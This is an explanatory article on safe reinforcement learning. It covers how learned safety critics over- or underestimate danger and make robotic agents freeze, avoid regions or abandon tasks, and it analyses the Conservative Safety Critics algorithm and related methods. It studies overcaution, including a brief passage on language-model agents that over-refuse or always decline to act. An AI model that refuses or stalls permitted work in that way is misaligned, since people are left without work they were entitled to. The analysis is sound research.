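# Overestimated danger and excessive caution in agents guided by learned safety estimates

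## What a learned danger estimate does, and what too much caution looks like

Some robots and software agents use a learned estimate of danger, a function fitted to past experience that estimates how likely an action is to end in a crash, a fall or some other harm. Designers use this estimate to steer the agent away from disasters. If the estimate is too high, the agent also avoids harmless things. It may stop moving, keep out of places it needs to enter, or leave its job unfinished. Roboticists have known about one form of this problem for well over a decade, and people now make a similar complaint about language models that refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning.

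### Rewards, costs and a limit on danger

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent might be a wheeled robot that carries linen across a hospital lobby. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position and speed, and the people around it) and picks an action, such as a speed and a turn. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on the state. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to be high when the task goes well, for instance when the robot gets closer to the ward. An episode is one run, from the start until the robot arrives, fails or runs out of time.

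Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them with each step, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so delay slightly lowers the return. A value function predicts the return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Many current systems use both an actor and a critic, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their value, which gives the actor feedback to improve.

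So far nothing represents harm. The designer could subtract points for each collision, but would have to guess how many. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who compared safe-learning methods in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), warn that a trivial penalty may fail to produce a careful policy and that an excessive one can leave the agent too conservative to explore. The common alternative is to record harm in a separate signal, the cost, and to cap it:

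maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost per episode ≤ χ

This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process. The danger limit, χ (chi), is the highest failure probability or total cost per episode that the designer allows. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest version, in which the cost is 1 if the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. An episode's total cost therefore can't exceed 1, so the expected total is the share of episodes that end in failure, and χ = 0.05 allows one episode in twenty to fail.

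In other settings, costs add up over an episode, and χ is a budget. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, is often run with a budget of 25. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a budget makes no sense when a unit of cost represents a catastrophe, so they set the limit to zero.

### The safety critic

A safety critic estimates future cost in the same way that an ordinary critic estimates future reward. Its estimate, usually written Q_C(s,a), is the cost to expect from now on if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent needs this forecast because danger often lies several steps ahead. For example, an agent that turns into a narrow gap between two trolleys incurs no cost until it collides two seconds later.

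With an all-or-nothing failure signal, the critic's output (the danger estimate) can be read as a probability. An estimate of 0.2 means that one in five such continuations should end in failure. With accumulating costs, the output is an expected future cost, which *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds to the cost already incurred to forecast the episode's total. Like much of the field, the paper discounts future costs as well as rewards, and a discounted estimate is not strictly a probability. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash that is sure to happen 100 steps from now gets an estimate of only about 0.37.

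Designers use the estimate in two ways. One is to filter actions, so that the system carries out an action the agent proposes only if its estimated danger is no higher than a rejection threshold ε. The other is to add a penalty in training by subtracting the estimated danger, times a multiplier λ, from the objective. Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the danger limit and lowers it otherwise. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use both the filter and the penalty.

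The estimate is hard to learn, mostly because failures are rare and each one gives so little information. Suppose an action fails once in 200 tries on average. After 100 tries, there is a 61% chance that the agent has seen no failures, in which case the action looks harmless. If it has seen exactly one, its data put the danger at 1%, twice the true rate. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes an extreme version of the first case, in which a harmless action has no reward and a harmful one has a reward of 1. A cost model whose data never included the harmful event predicts zero cost for both, so the agent picks the harmful one. Raising the penalty weight does not help, because both predicted costs are still zero.

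It is also hard to tell which step went wrong when the only signal comes at the end of a long episode. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the same total over the episode's steps, which leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the critic a better-behaved target to fit. *COP-Q* (2026) lost its safety advantage over a simpler baseline when its learner received only a yes-or-no signal for whether a simulated walking robot was still up, and training became unstable on two of the robots. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that learns only from its own experience must fail a few times to learn what failure is.

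An estimate is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that actions given a 5% chance of failure fail about 5% of the time. Critics err in both directions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, checked two established methods and found that their critics consistently underestimated future cost during training. Overestimation is therefore not inevitable, but some designers build it in on purpose because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

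### Freezing, region avoidance and task abandonment

Freezing means staying still, or repeating some harmless action, instead of pursuing the task. The classic case is a robot moving through a crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman was writing about classical planners, which had no learned critic, but the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports the same behaviour in planners trained by reinforcement learning, where a robot surrounded by people halts because most of its available actions count as risky. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) traces part of this to the training signal, because collisions are rare but carry large penalties, and standing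 still reliably avoids those penalties.

Region avoidance means that the agent keeps moving but never enters some part of its environment. For example, the agent in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) receives an internal penalty, a kind of artificial fear, in states that resemble dangerous ones. A threshold sets how readily the penalty applies. When the threshold was too low, the agent never went near the feared states. It survived longer but found the goal less often.

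Task abandonment is ending a task, or letting it lapse, when the agent could have completed it within the danger limit. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent has to reach a target, stay out of unsafe states and keep its running costs low. Several of the comparison methods often kept costs low by staying in "safe but unproductive regions" instead of finishing. The paper's method reached the target more often and at a lower average cost, which suggests that the other methods' failures to finish were avoidable.

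These categories overlap. For example, a linen robot that freezes until time runs out also fails to complete its task, and it may have frozen because the only route to the ward passed through a region it would not enter.

### When caution is excessive

Any of these outward behaviours can be correct, including region avoidance. In the driving map of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the safety critic assigns a high probability of violation to moves that lead towards a school during school hours or into a military zone. The agent keeps out and still learns an optimal policy, so there is no reason to train the avoidance away.

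Caution is excessive only if some policy can complete the task while keeping its true expected cost within the danger limit χ, regardless of the critic's estimate.

Evidence that a critic overestimates danger does not establish that the robot is too cautious, or the reverse. Suppose crossing the lobby is the only risky part of the linen robot's trip and ends in a collision 2% of the time. The critic estimates the danger at 20%, which is above the rejection threshold of 10%, so the robot stays where it is. That is too cautious if the hospital accepts a 5% risk per trip, but correct if it accepts only 1%, even though the estimate is ten times too high. If the critic had estimated 4%, it would still have doubled the true risk, but the error would not have affected the robot's behaviour, because 4% is below the threshold.

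Waiting for a group of visitors to pass and then crossing is not excessive, because a pause is excessive only if it keeps the robot from finishing its task. A single safe crossing is weak evidence that the risk was low, since even a crossing with a 30% chance of collision usually goes well.

Applying the test takes some knowledge of what was possible, which can come from a different policy that does better in the same place. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal put a robot and 21 simulated pedestrians into an arena three metres square. ORCA, a standard geometric avoidance rule, had the exact position and velocity of everyone present but reached the goal without a collision in only 74.8% of episodes, and it froze more as the crowd grew. Their own learned policy had less information and succeeded in 86.4%. So at least some of ORCA's freezing was probably avoidable, although the averages don't show which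 stops were.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a test of agents built on language models, gives every task a harmless and a risky version that differ in a single fact, such as whether an approval exists. The request and the available actions are the same in both. The test replays the agent's choice in both versions and scores rule violations in the risky version separately from successful completion in each. An agent that always declines to act gets a perfect score on rule violations and zero on completion in both versions.

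### Why cost figures hide the problem

Most safety results report safety violations first, and no agent can do better on that measure than one that does nothing, since it never crashes and satisfies every limit. Its critic could rate an empty corridor as deadly, and the results would still show zero violations.

Real results come close to this. Wagner and colleagues compared their method with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older and widely used method, on a simulated task in which a small car has to push an object to a target past hazards. CPO had a much lower average cost than the newer method (4.2 against 14), but also a lower average reward (−1.4 against 0.53). Wagner and colleagues speak of policies that collapse into "trivially safe but task-ineffective" behaviour. The description seems fair, but the case does not strictly pass the test above, because neither policy's results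 show that the task was possible within the cost limit. The limit was zero, and the newer method still broke it in 29% of its episodes.

The obvious remedy is to report the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, and to split the failures by kind. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts collisions and timeouts separately, where a timeout means the robot has not arrived within three times the duration of a straight-line trip. Too much caution shows up as timeouts and too little as collisions. *HiCrowd* also records how often the robot's velocity falls to zero, while Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal count every time step in which its speed is below a low threshold. Both measures would miss a robot that shuffles back and forth in front of a crowd, even though it is effectively frozen.

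Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot with the same penalty for a timeout as for a collision. It timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes at every crowd size, which suggests that it rarely froze, but it collided with pedestrians in 4.5% of episodes with five people in the room and 17.4% with ten.

Timeouts alone do not show that the danger estimate is to blame, because a robot can also run out of time if it never learned the route. Testing the critic requires comparing predicted with observed danger. Gao and colleagues averaged the actual discounted cost over 1,000 episodes and subtracted it from the critic's estimate; a positive difference means overestimation. A finer check is to group actions by their predicted danger and count the failures in each group. If only 2% of the actions rated near 20% end badly, the critic overestimates danger in that range.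 An overall average can hide such errors, since it can be zero when the critic is ten points too high in crowds and ten points too low near the stairs. Gao and colleagues also drew their episodes from the agent's current policy, so their comparison covers only the situations that policy gets into. If the filter always rejects an action, nobody can observe how often it fails unless they switch the filter off in a simulator and let the robot try it.

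## Critics that overestimate danger on purpose

The critics that Gao and colleagues tested underestimated future cost, and most designers who inflate danger estimates do so to counter this error. Even when a critic is well trained and its errors average out to zero, the agent will still act on estimates that are too low, because the policy favors actions with low estimates, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake.

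### How an unbiased critic misleads a policy

Suppose the linen robot has five routes through the lobby, each with a true collision risk of 10%. For each route the critic's estimate is equally likely to come out at 5% or 15%, so on average it is right. But the robot takes the route with the lowest estimate, which is 5% unless all five came out at 15%, and that happens only once in 32 times. The average estimate for the chosen route is therefore 5.3%, about half the true danger. In general, if each action's estimate carries an error e that averages zero,

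E[minₐ (Q_C(s,a) + e)] ≤ minₐ Q_C(s,a)

Training steers the policy most strongly towards actions the critic rates as low in danger when the agent is over its danger limit.

The error also spreads, because a critic learns an action's danger partly from its own estimate for the next step. One low estimate becomes part of the training target for the steps that lead up to it. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that learned off-policy, meaning from stored experience that earlier versions of its policy had collected. They compared the critic's estimates with the actual discounted cost over 100 episodes and found severe underestimation, along with poor compliance with the cost limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) name this bias as one of two main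 obstacles to safe off-policy training, along with exploration that ignores cost.

A wrong danger estimate does more damage than a wrong reward estimate. A reward critic can get all its numbers wrong and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But training sets the penalty multiplier λ by comparing the danger estimate with a fixed limit, as Wu and colleagues point out. If the limit is 25, the true cost 27 and the estimate 24, training lowers λ when it should raise it. If the true cost is 24 and the estimate 27, training raises λ even though the policy is already within the limit. Inflating the estimate makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

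### Ways to raise the estimate

A common remedy is to train several critics and use a high estimate from among them. The method in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has four cost critics and builds each training target from the larger of two picked at random, so that a single low estimate is less likely to make an action look safe. Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound:

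inflated estimate = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation

If five critics estimate the danger at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the mean is 6% and the standard deviation is 2.8 points, so adding k = 2 standard deviations to the mean gives 11.7%. When the critics agree, the formula adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues instead have each critic predict a range of possible costs, then pool the predictions and discard the lowest. The method in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset and keeps the average estimate above a set floor only for actions that are unsafe or that the data do not cover.

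Inflation leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from. If the hospital allows a 5% risk per trip, a route with a true risk of 4% is acceptable, but it is ruled out if the critic puts the risk at 6%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can limit reward. The method in *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also adds a multiple of the standard deviation, so it narrows the choice in the same way. To reduce the inflation, Wu and colleagues keep the policy steady around a good solution long enough to collect data there, so that the critics start to agree and the standard deviation falls. This let them use k = 0.5 on the two tasks where they examined the combined method.

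Gao and colleagues argue that overestimating or underestimating danger can each help or hurt, depending on the agent's state. Overestimation discourages exploration, which is useful near real hazards but makes the agent too conservative elsewhere. Underestimation encourages exploration and is most harmful near hazards.

Their method therefore keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost, and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

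target = c + β·c_I + γ × (estimate for the next step)

The real cost is c, and c_I is the extra cost, which grows with the similarity between the current state and its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the observed cost and falls when the estimate is above it. The update also multiplies β by a factor that shrinks during training, so the inflation is temporary by design. In the paper's measurements, the critic's error moved towards zero instead of settling above it.

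Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward in all three cases, and the agent broke its cost limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. So a larger overestimate did not reliably make the agent safer, at least when it was the same everywhere, regardless of where the hazards were.

### The Conservative Safety Critics algorithm

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a single critic and build the inflation into its training. The critic's parameters minimise

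α × (average Q_C for stored actions − average Q_C for the current policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q_C(s,a) − target)²

The squared term trains the critic in the usual way, toward a target of the cost just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The term multiplied by α lowers the loss when the critic rates the current policy's actions as more dangerous than the actions in its stored data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took this term from conservative Q-learning, which holds down reward estimates for unfamiliar actions, and reversed its sign.

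It is easiest to see what the term does if the critic is just a table with one entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

Q_C(s,a) = target + α × (π(a|s)/p(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s, and p(a|s) is that action's share of the stored data for the state. Take α = 0.5 and an action that the policy picks 60% of the time but that makes up only 30% of the data. The term adds 0.5, so a true danger of 2% becomes an estimate of 52%. For an action that the policy picks half as often as the data contain it, the term subtracts 0.25.

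The inflation is therefore uneven, falling on actions the policy has recently come to favour, whether or not they are dangerous. Its average over the policy's own choices is never negative. It also builds up, because the target includes the next step's estimate, which is already inflated. Over a very long episode, an extra 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.01/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 1, the entire range of a probability.

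When the filter rejects an action because Q_C(s,a) > ε, the policy proposes another. If all 100 tries fail, the system takes the sampled action with the lowest danger estimate, even though that estimate is above the threshold. In the paper's description of the practical version, which differs slightly from its algorithm listing, the system draws all 100 samples and, if several pass, takes the one with the lowest estimate. Taken literally, this description makes ε irrelevant, because the system picks the sample with the lowest estimate whether or not any pass.

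The threshold itself moves during training:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous epoch)

An epoch is one round of collecting episodes and then updating the policy and critic. The fewer failures in one epoch, the more danger the filter allows in the next.

The policy update uses advantages. An action's reward advantage A_R is how much more return it brings than the policy's average choice in the same state, and its cost advantage A_C is how much more danger it brings. The update looks for a new policy that does the following:

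maximise the average A_R, subject to:
failure rate of the old policy + (average Â_C)/(1 − γ) ≤ χ
average KL divergence between the old and new policies ≤ δ

The hat on Â_C marks the inflated version, which comes from the safety critic. The KL divergence measures how differently two policies choose actions, so δ limits how far the policy can move in one update. Training enforces the danger limit through the multiplier λ. An inflated critic can therefore affect the agent both when the filter screens an action and when the update changes the policy.

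Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, and reported up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. These results support the algorithm as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for the threshold and the formal guarantee, which look quite different when the published settings are substituted into them.

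### The threshold at the published settings

The main experiments used γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and χ = 0.03, although the caption to the full results gives χ as 0.05. With χ = 0.03, the threshold is at most 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so even after an epoch with no failures, an action passes only if the critic's estimate of its danger is 0.03% or less. The threshold is 0.0002 after an epoch in which 1% of episodes failed, zero at 3%, and −0.0002 at 5%, which no probability can satisfy. The algorithm also starts with the recorded failure rate set to χ, so the threshold is zero throughout the first epoch.

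This filter can reject almost every action even when the critic doesn't overestimate danger. If a policy fails in 1% of its episodes, which is well inside the limit, a perfectly calibrated critic would put the danger of its typical action at the start of an episode near 1%, or 50 times the threshold. Discounting lowers the estimate to about 0.37% if the failures come 100 steps in, but that is still 18 times the threshold. The mismatch arises because the factor 1 − γ divides a limit meant for a whole episode by 100, and the filter then compares the result with an estimate that also covers many future steps.

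In practice, then, the fallback probably chooses most actions. It depends only on how the critic ranks the samples, so adding 0.3 to every estimate would not change the choice. An agent with this fallback can therefore keep moving even when its critic rates everything as dangerous. The experiments with χ = 0 support this, because the agents still trained even though the threshold could never rise above zero. They failed quite often at first and much less after about 500 episodes, and their reward grew more slowly than under looser limits.

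### What the theorems require

Theorem 1 bounds the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

V_C(new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

V_C(new) is the new policy's failure probability, and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. ε_C is the largest change in expected danger, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest; it is unrelated to the threshold ε.

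The ε_C term is a worst-case allowance, needed because data from the old policy cannot fully show which states the new policy will visit. At the published settings, √(2δ) is 0.141 and γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the allowance is about 1,400 × ε_C. The proof uses the cautious bound ε_C ≤ 2, which makes the allowance about 2,800. Because a probability can never exceed 1, an upper limit this large does not constrain it.

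Overestimation is supposed to cancel this allowance. For the new policy's failure probability to stay below χ, the proof requires

Δ > √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)·ζ

which comes to about 14 × ε_C, or 28 when ε_C is 2. The critic would have to overestimate the cost advantage by 28 on average. But the method caps Q_C at 1, and an advantage is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so the error cannot be larger than 2. At these settings the worst-case guarantee is out of reach.

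A smaller ε_C would reduce the required overestimate proportionally. True failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so ε_C cannot exceed 1, which halves the requirement to 14. If no update changed the expected danger in any state by more than 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 would be enough. With a maximum change of 0.001, the required overestimate would be 0.014, which is attainable but still almost half of the 3% danger limit.

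The limit on policy changes does not make ε_C that small. If the KL divergence stayed below δ in every state, Pinsker's inequality, which the proof already uses, would give ε_C ≤ √(δ/2), or about 0.07, and the required overestimate would be 0.99. The algorithm limits only the average divergence, so the policy can change more in some states. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also note that nobody can calculate ε_C before an update, because it depends on the policy that the update produces.

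A second gap between the proof and the running program is that the proof assumes every action the agent took had passed the threshold, which is false whenever the fallback is used. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but say that it holds for most of the run. Their plots show failure rates falling below the limit, which is good evidence that the agent became safe but does not show that its actions passed the filter.

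The allowance also appears in a bound that Gao and colleagues prove for another algorithm. The final term is the same, except that the extra cost from the memory replaces Δ/(1 − γ). Bounds of this type can show whether increasing a setting raises or lowers the risk, even when they are far too loose to certify a particular robot.

Theorem 2 concerns the reward. After T updates, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return is at most

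log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K × (sum of λ over all updates)/(ηT)

where |A| is the number of actions, η is the learning rate and K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)². A stricter danger limit makes K larger and so allows slower learning, which is what the experiments with different limits found. At the published settings, though, K can be as large as 5,601, and moving χ all the way from 0 to 1 would change that by only 1.

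The λ term shrinks only if the average λ shrinks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum of λ stays bounded because λ falls with every update. That is hard to reconcile with the design of λ, a multiplier meant to rise when estimated danger exceeds the limit. An inflated critic makes the estimate exceed the limit more often.

The proof's more detailed version of K contains the term −2Δ/(1 − γ), so in theory more overestimation always improves the reward guarantee. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say in their appendix that one could in principle raise α, and with it Δ, as far as one liked, but that they would "no longer have a practical algorithm". With a heavily inflated critic, no sampled action would pass the threshold, so the program would keep sampling forever and policy execution would stop. To prevent this, they capped sampling at 100 tries, after which the agent acts even though no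 action has passed the threshold.

The paper used α = 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. This is surprising because α is supposed to control the amount of overestimation, and these values differ by a factor of 100. The fallback may be part of the reason, because it ignores the level of the estimates. It is also possible that successive policies differ little, so π(a|s)/p(a|s) stays close to 1 and α has little to multiply. The paper does not report how much the critic overestimated at each value, so the result cannot separate these explanations. The result suggests that α needs little tuning on these tasks, but it does not show that the amount of overestimation is harmless.

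### Inflating only where the critic is uncertain

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that a conservative critic blurs the difference between actions that are dangerous and actions that are merely unfamiliar. Their Uncertain Safety Critic keeps the penalty but weights it by how unsure the critic is about each stored sample. The uncertainty score is

u(s,a) = gᵀ (Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + κI)⁻¹ g

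Here g lists how much the critic's output for (s,a) would change with each of its parameters, the sum runs over the batch of samples in the current training step, and κ is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if the estimate depends on parameters that few other samples in the batch pin down. The weight on the penalty is then

ũ = log(1 + u), doubled if the sample's estimated cost is above the batch average

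Under this formula, u stays below 1 because each sample is itself part of the batch. The weight can thus reach at most 0.69 for a sample with below-average estimated cost and 1.39 for one above the average. The inflation is largest for samples that are both uncertain and apparently costly, and very small for well-known safe ones.

The critic's full training loss, averaged over the batch, is

½ (Q_C(s,a) − target)² + ½ ũ × (log Σ exp z(s,a′) − z(s,a))

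where z is the danger estimate after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and the sum runs over alternative actions a′ drawn at random from everything the agent could do. Bharadhwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives from the current policy. Random draws are more likely to include truly dangerous actions, which a reasonably trained policy would avoid.

The sign of the penalty is puzzling, because minimising this loss would lower the estimated danger of the random alternatives and raise that of the recorded action. The penalty in Conservative Safety Critics does the opposite, and according to the text accompanying the formula, the loss should grow when the alternatives look safer than the recorded action. The short conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), prints the same formula. An error in the write-up seems the most likely explanation,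 but anyone reproducing the method should check the released code.

Weighting alone leaves a problem, which Bethell and colleagues recognise. A region with little data keeps its high uncertainty, so the critic may go on penalising it indefinitely. They add a refinement step after each update. It picks the most uncertain samples in the batch, finds each one's nearest neighbours among the samples the critic is confident about, and builds an artificial target from the neighbours' costs:

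c_u = Σₖ wₖcₖ, with each weight wₖ proportional to 1/distance

For example, with one neighbour at distance 1 and cost 0.2, and another at distance 3 and cost 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the target is 0.15. The critic then moves towards these targets by minimising

average of [½ (Q_C − c_u)² + b × max(0, D − d)²]

where D measures how far the critic's predictions have moved from their previous values, d is the movement allowed for free, and b sets the penalty for going further.

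This refinement assumes that nearby situations are about equally dangerous, which is false at the edge of a staircase. Also, cₖ appears to be the cost recorded at a single step, while Q_C is supposed to estimate all future cost. If so, the refinement would tend to pull uncertain estimates down, sometimes too far. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, since removing the refinement raised the average training cost on all six tasks.

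To see whether the new critic had a more accurate picture of danger, Bethell and colleagues compared predicted cost maps with the true one in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a small car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower is better on all three measures:

| Error in the cost map | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (does estimated danger rise and fall in the right places?) | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
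| Contrast (does the map separate safe from hazardous areas?) | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Entropy (are the predicted hazards as concentrated as the real ones?) | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The gradient matters because the policy learns by following it towards lower estimated danger. The conservative critic's gradient error was more than three times the plain critic's, although it varied widely (±1.37). The reported 83% reduction in gradient error, from 0.58 to 0.10, is relative to the plain critic. The reduction is 95% relative to the conservative critic, whose excess caution the method is meant to correct.

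The conservative critic did best on contrast. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to the critic inflating cost uniformly across the map, but uniform inflation can't fully explain the result, because adding the same amount everywhere changes neither the slope of a map nor the difference between two areas. The gradient error of 1.95 means that the inflation was uneven, as expected from the α term, and some of that unevenness may have helped distinguish the hazards from their surroundings.

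These numbers come from a single task, and Bethell and colleagues did not test the complete 2020 algorithm. They put a conservative critic into a different learning method, with costs that add up over an episode instead of a single failure signal. Their filter also has a fixed threshold of 0.3, and one contact with a hazard has a cost of 0.2. The cost maps are therefore evidence about the inflation penalty in a new setting, but they do not show how distorted the critic was in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' own experiments.

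## Overestimates that nobody intended

A safety critic can overestimate danger even when its designer did nothing to inflate its estimates. Sometimes an estimate is calibrated and is too high only compared with the level of danger a better policy could achieve.

### Danger under a clumsy policy

The danger estimate assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy, so it depends on the agent's current skill. Suppose the linen robot's route passes through a narrow service corridor. A skilled robot would hit the wall there 1% of the time, but this one has barely started training and hits it 40% of the time. The critic's estimate of 40% is correct, but a filter with a rejection threshold of 10% keeps the robot out of a corridor that it could learn to use safely.

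Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare an agent that overestimates danger to a learner driver who runs off narrow roads a few times, decides that such roads are very dangerous and stops practising on them. They find this problem in Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a task policy is trained to earn reward and a recovery policy takes over when the critic rates the task policy's action as too dangerous. But the critic estimates what would happen if the task policy stayed in control, and it learns these estimates before the task policy has had any training. As a result, it rates many states as deadly even though a good recovery policy could leave them safely.

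Zhang and colleagues' own critic assumes that the recovery policy takes over after the action. With the best possible recovery policy, this picks out the dead ends, which are states that lead to failure whatever the agent does. A car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time is in a dead end. If the environment has no randomness, the danger in every other state short of failure is zero, because some policy avoids failure from there. The best recovery policy is at least as safe as the task policy, so

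Q_C(s,a) under the best recovery policy ≤ Q_C(s,a) under the task policy

At the same threshold, the dead-end filter therefore passes every action that Recovery RL's filter would pass, and possibly more.

Zhang and colleagues tested both filters in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, and ended each episode at the first safety violation. In one test they took policies that had learned without any safety constraint and added each filter in turn:

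| Task | Filter | Return | Episodes with a violation | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (simple robot) | Recovery RL | 5.5 | 11.6% | 55% |
| | Dead-end | 10.6 | 0% | 28% |
| CarGoal1 (car) | Recovery RL | 0.1 | 3.4% | 61% |
| | Dead-end | 8.2 | 2.8% | 33% |
| DoggoGoal1 (four-legged robot) | Recovery RL | 0.8 | 0% | 99% |
| | Dead-end | 13.3 | 0.2% | 78% |

Because the underlying policy was the same in each pair, the difference in return comes from the filters. The choice of policy behind the estimate explains only part of that difference. A version of Recovery RL with multi-step planning for its recovery policy was much less conservative than the original, but it still intervened often. Zhang and colleagues attribute these interventions to its estimates for actions that were missing from the training data. Their full method avoids using such estimates.

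The lower estimate is valid only if a competent recovery policy takes over. When Zhang and colleagues trained new task policies with the filters in place, the car's return was 15.4 with the dead-end filter and 1.8 with Recovery RL. However, the violation rate was also higher with the dead-end filter, at 9.1% against 4.3%.

A critic can also overestimate danger when its training doesn't account for the filter that uses its estimates. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the critic should estimate the danger for an agent whose later actions will also be filtered, but its training targets use later actions from the unfiltered policy. The estimate therefore leaves out some of the protection the agent will have. The paper's method counters excess pessimism by training the critic further as the policy changes. When a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to move faster, it earned significantly more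 reward with this method than with a critic that had stopped learning.

### Discounting and distant goals

Some methods estimate the probability of success instead of the probability of failure. The discount factor then makes distant goals look unlikely. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, the agent must reach its target safely and cheaply, with at least a required probability p of success. Each update passes the value of reaching the target back by one step and multiplies it by γ. If the agent is certain to arrive in T steps, its score at the start is therefore only γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 300,

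0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so a certain success gets a score of about 5%. The paper sets p at 0.5. With γ = 0.99, any target more than 68 steps away would miss that requirement, even if the agent never failed.

A larger γ helps. The paper's method uses 0.999, which moves the cut-off to 692 steps, but the methods it competes with did significantly worse at 0.999 than at 0.99. The paper instead corrects the score with a compensation factor φ:

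φ = average of γ^T over successful runs
corrected probability = score / φ

If the linen robot reaches a ward 300 steps away in 90% of its runs and times out in the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.049 = 0.044. Dividing by 0.049 recovers the 90%. A separate network learns this divisor, φ, from successful runs. Its target for each state along the way is γ raised to the number of steps left.

The original score is a proven lower bound on the probability of success, but the corrected score can be too high if the network underestimates φ. The correction also accounts only for delay. The paper's main update rule gives targets and unsafe states equal values with opposite signs, so possible failures offset possible successes. One step before the end, a 75% chance of reaching the target and a 25% chance of entering an unsafe state give a corrected score of 50%.

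In the paper's tests on FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice with holes, the corrected score was much closer to the true probability of success than the score from a simpler update rule. In the simulated robot tasks, the factor also reduced running costs while the agents still reached their targets often enough. Costs fell because the algorithm tries to reduce them only in states where it estimates that the agent meets the required probability. In other states, it only tries to raise that probability, so an agent whose score is too low keeps incurring costs to raise a probability that is already high enough.

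Requiring too much reliability has a similar effect. On a simulated hopping robot, values of p between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply with little gain. With p = 0, the robot barely moved because standing still had the lowest cost.

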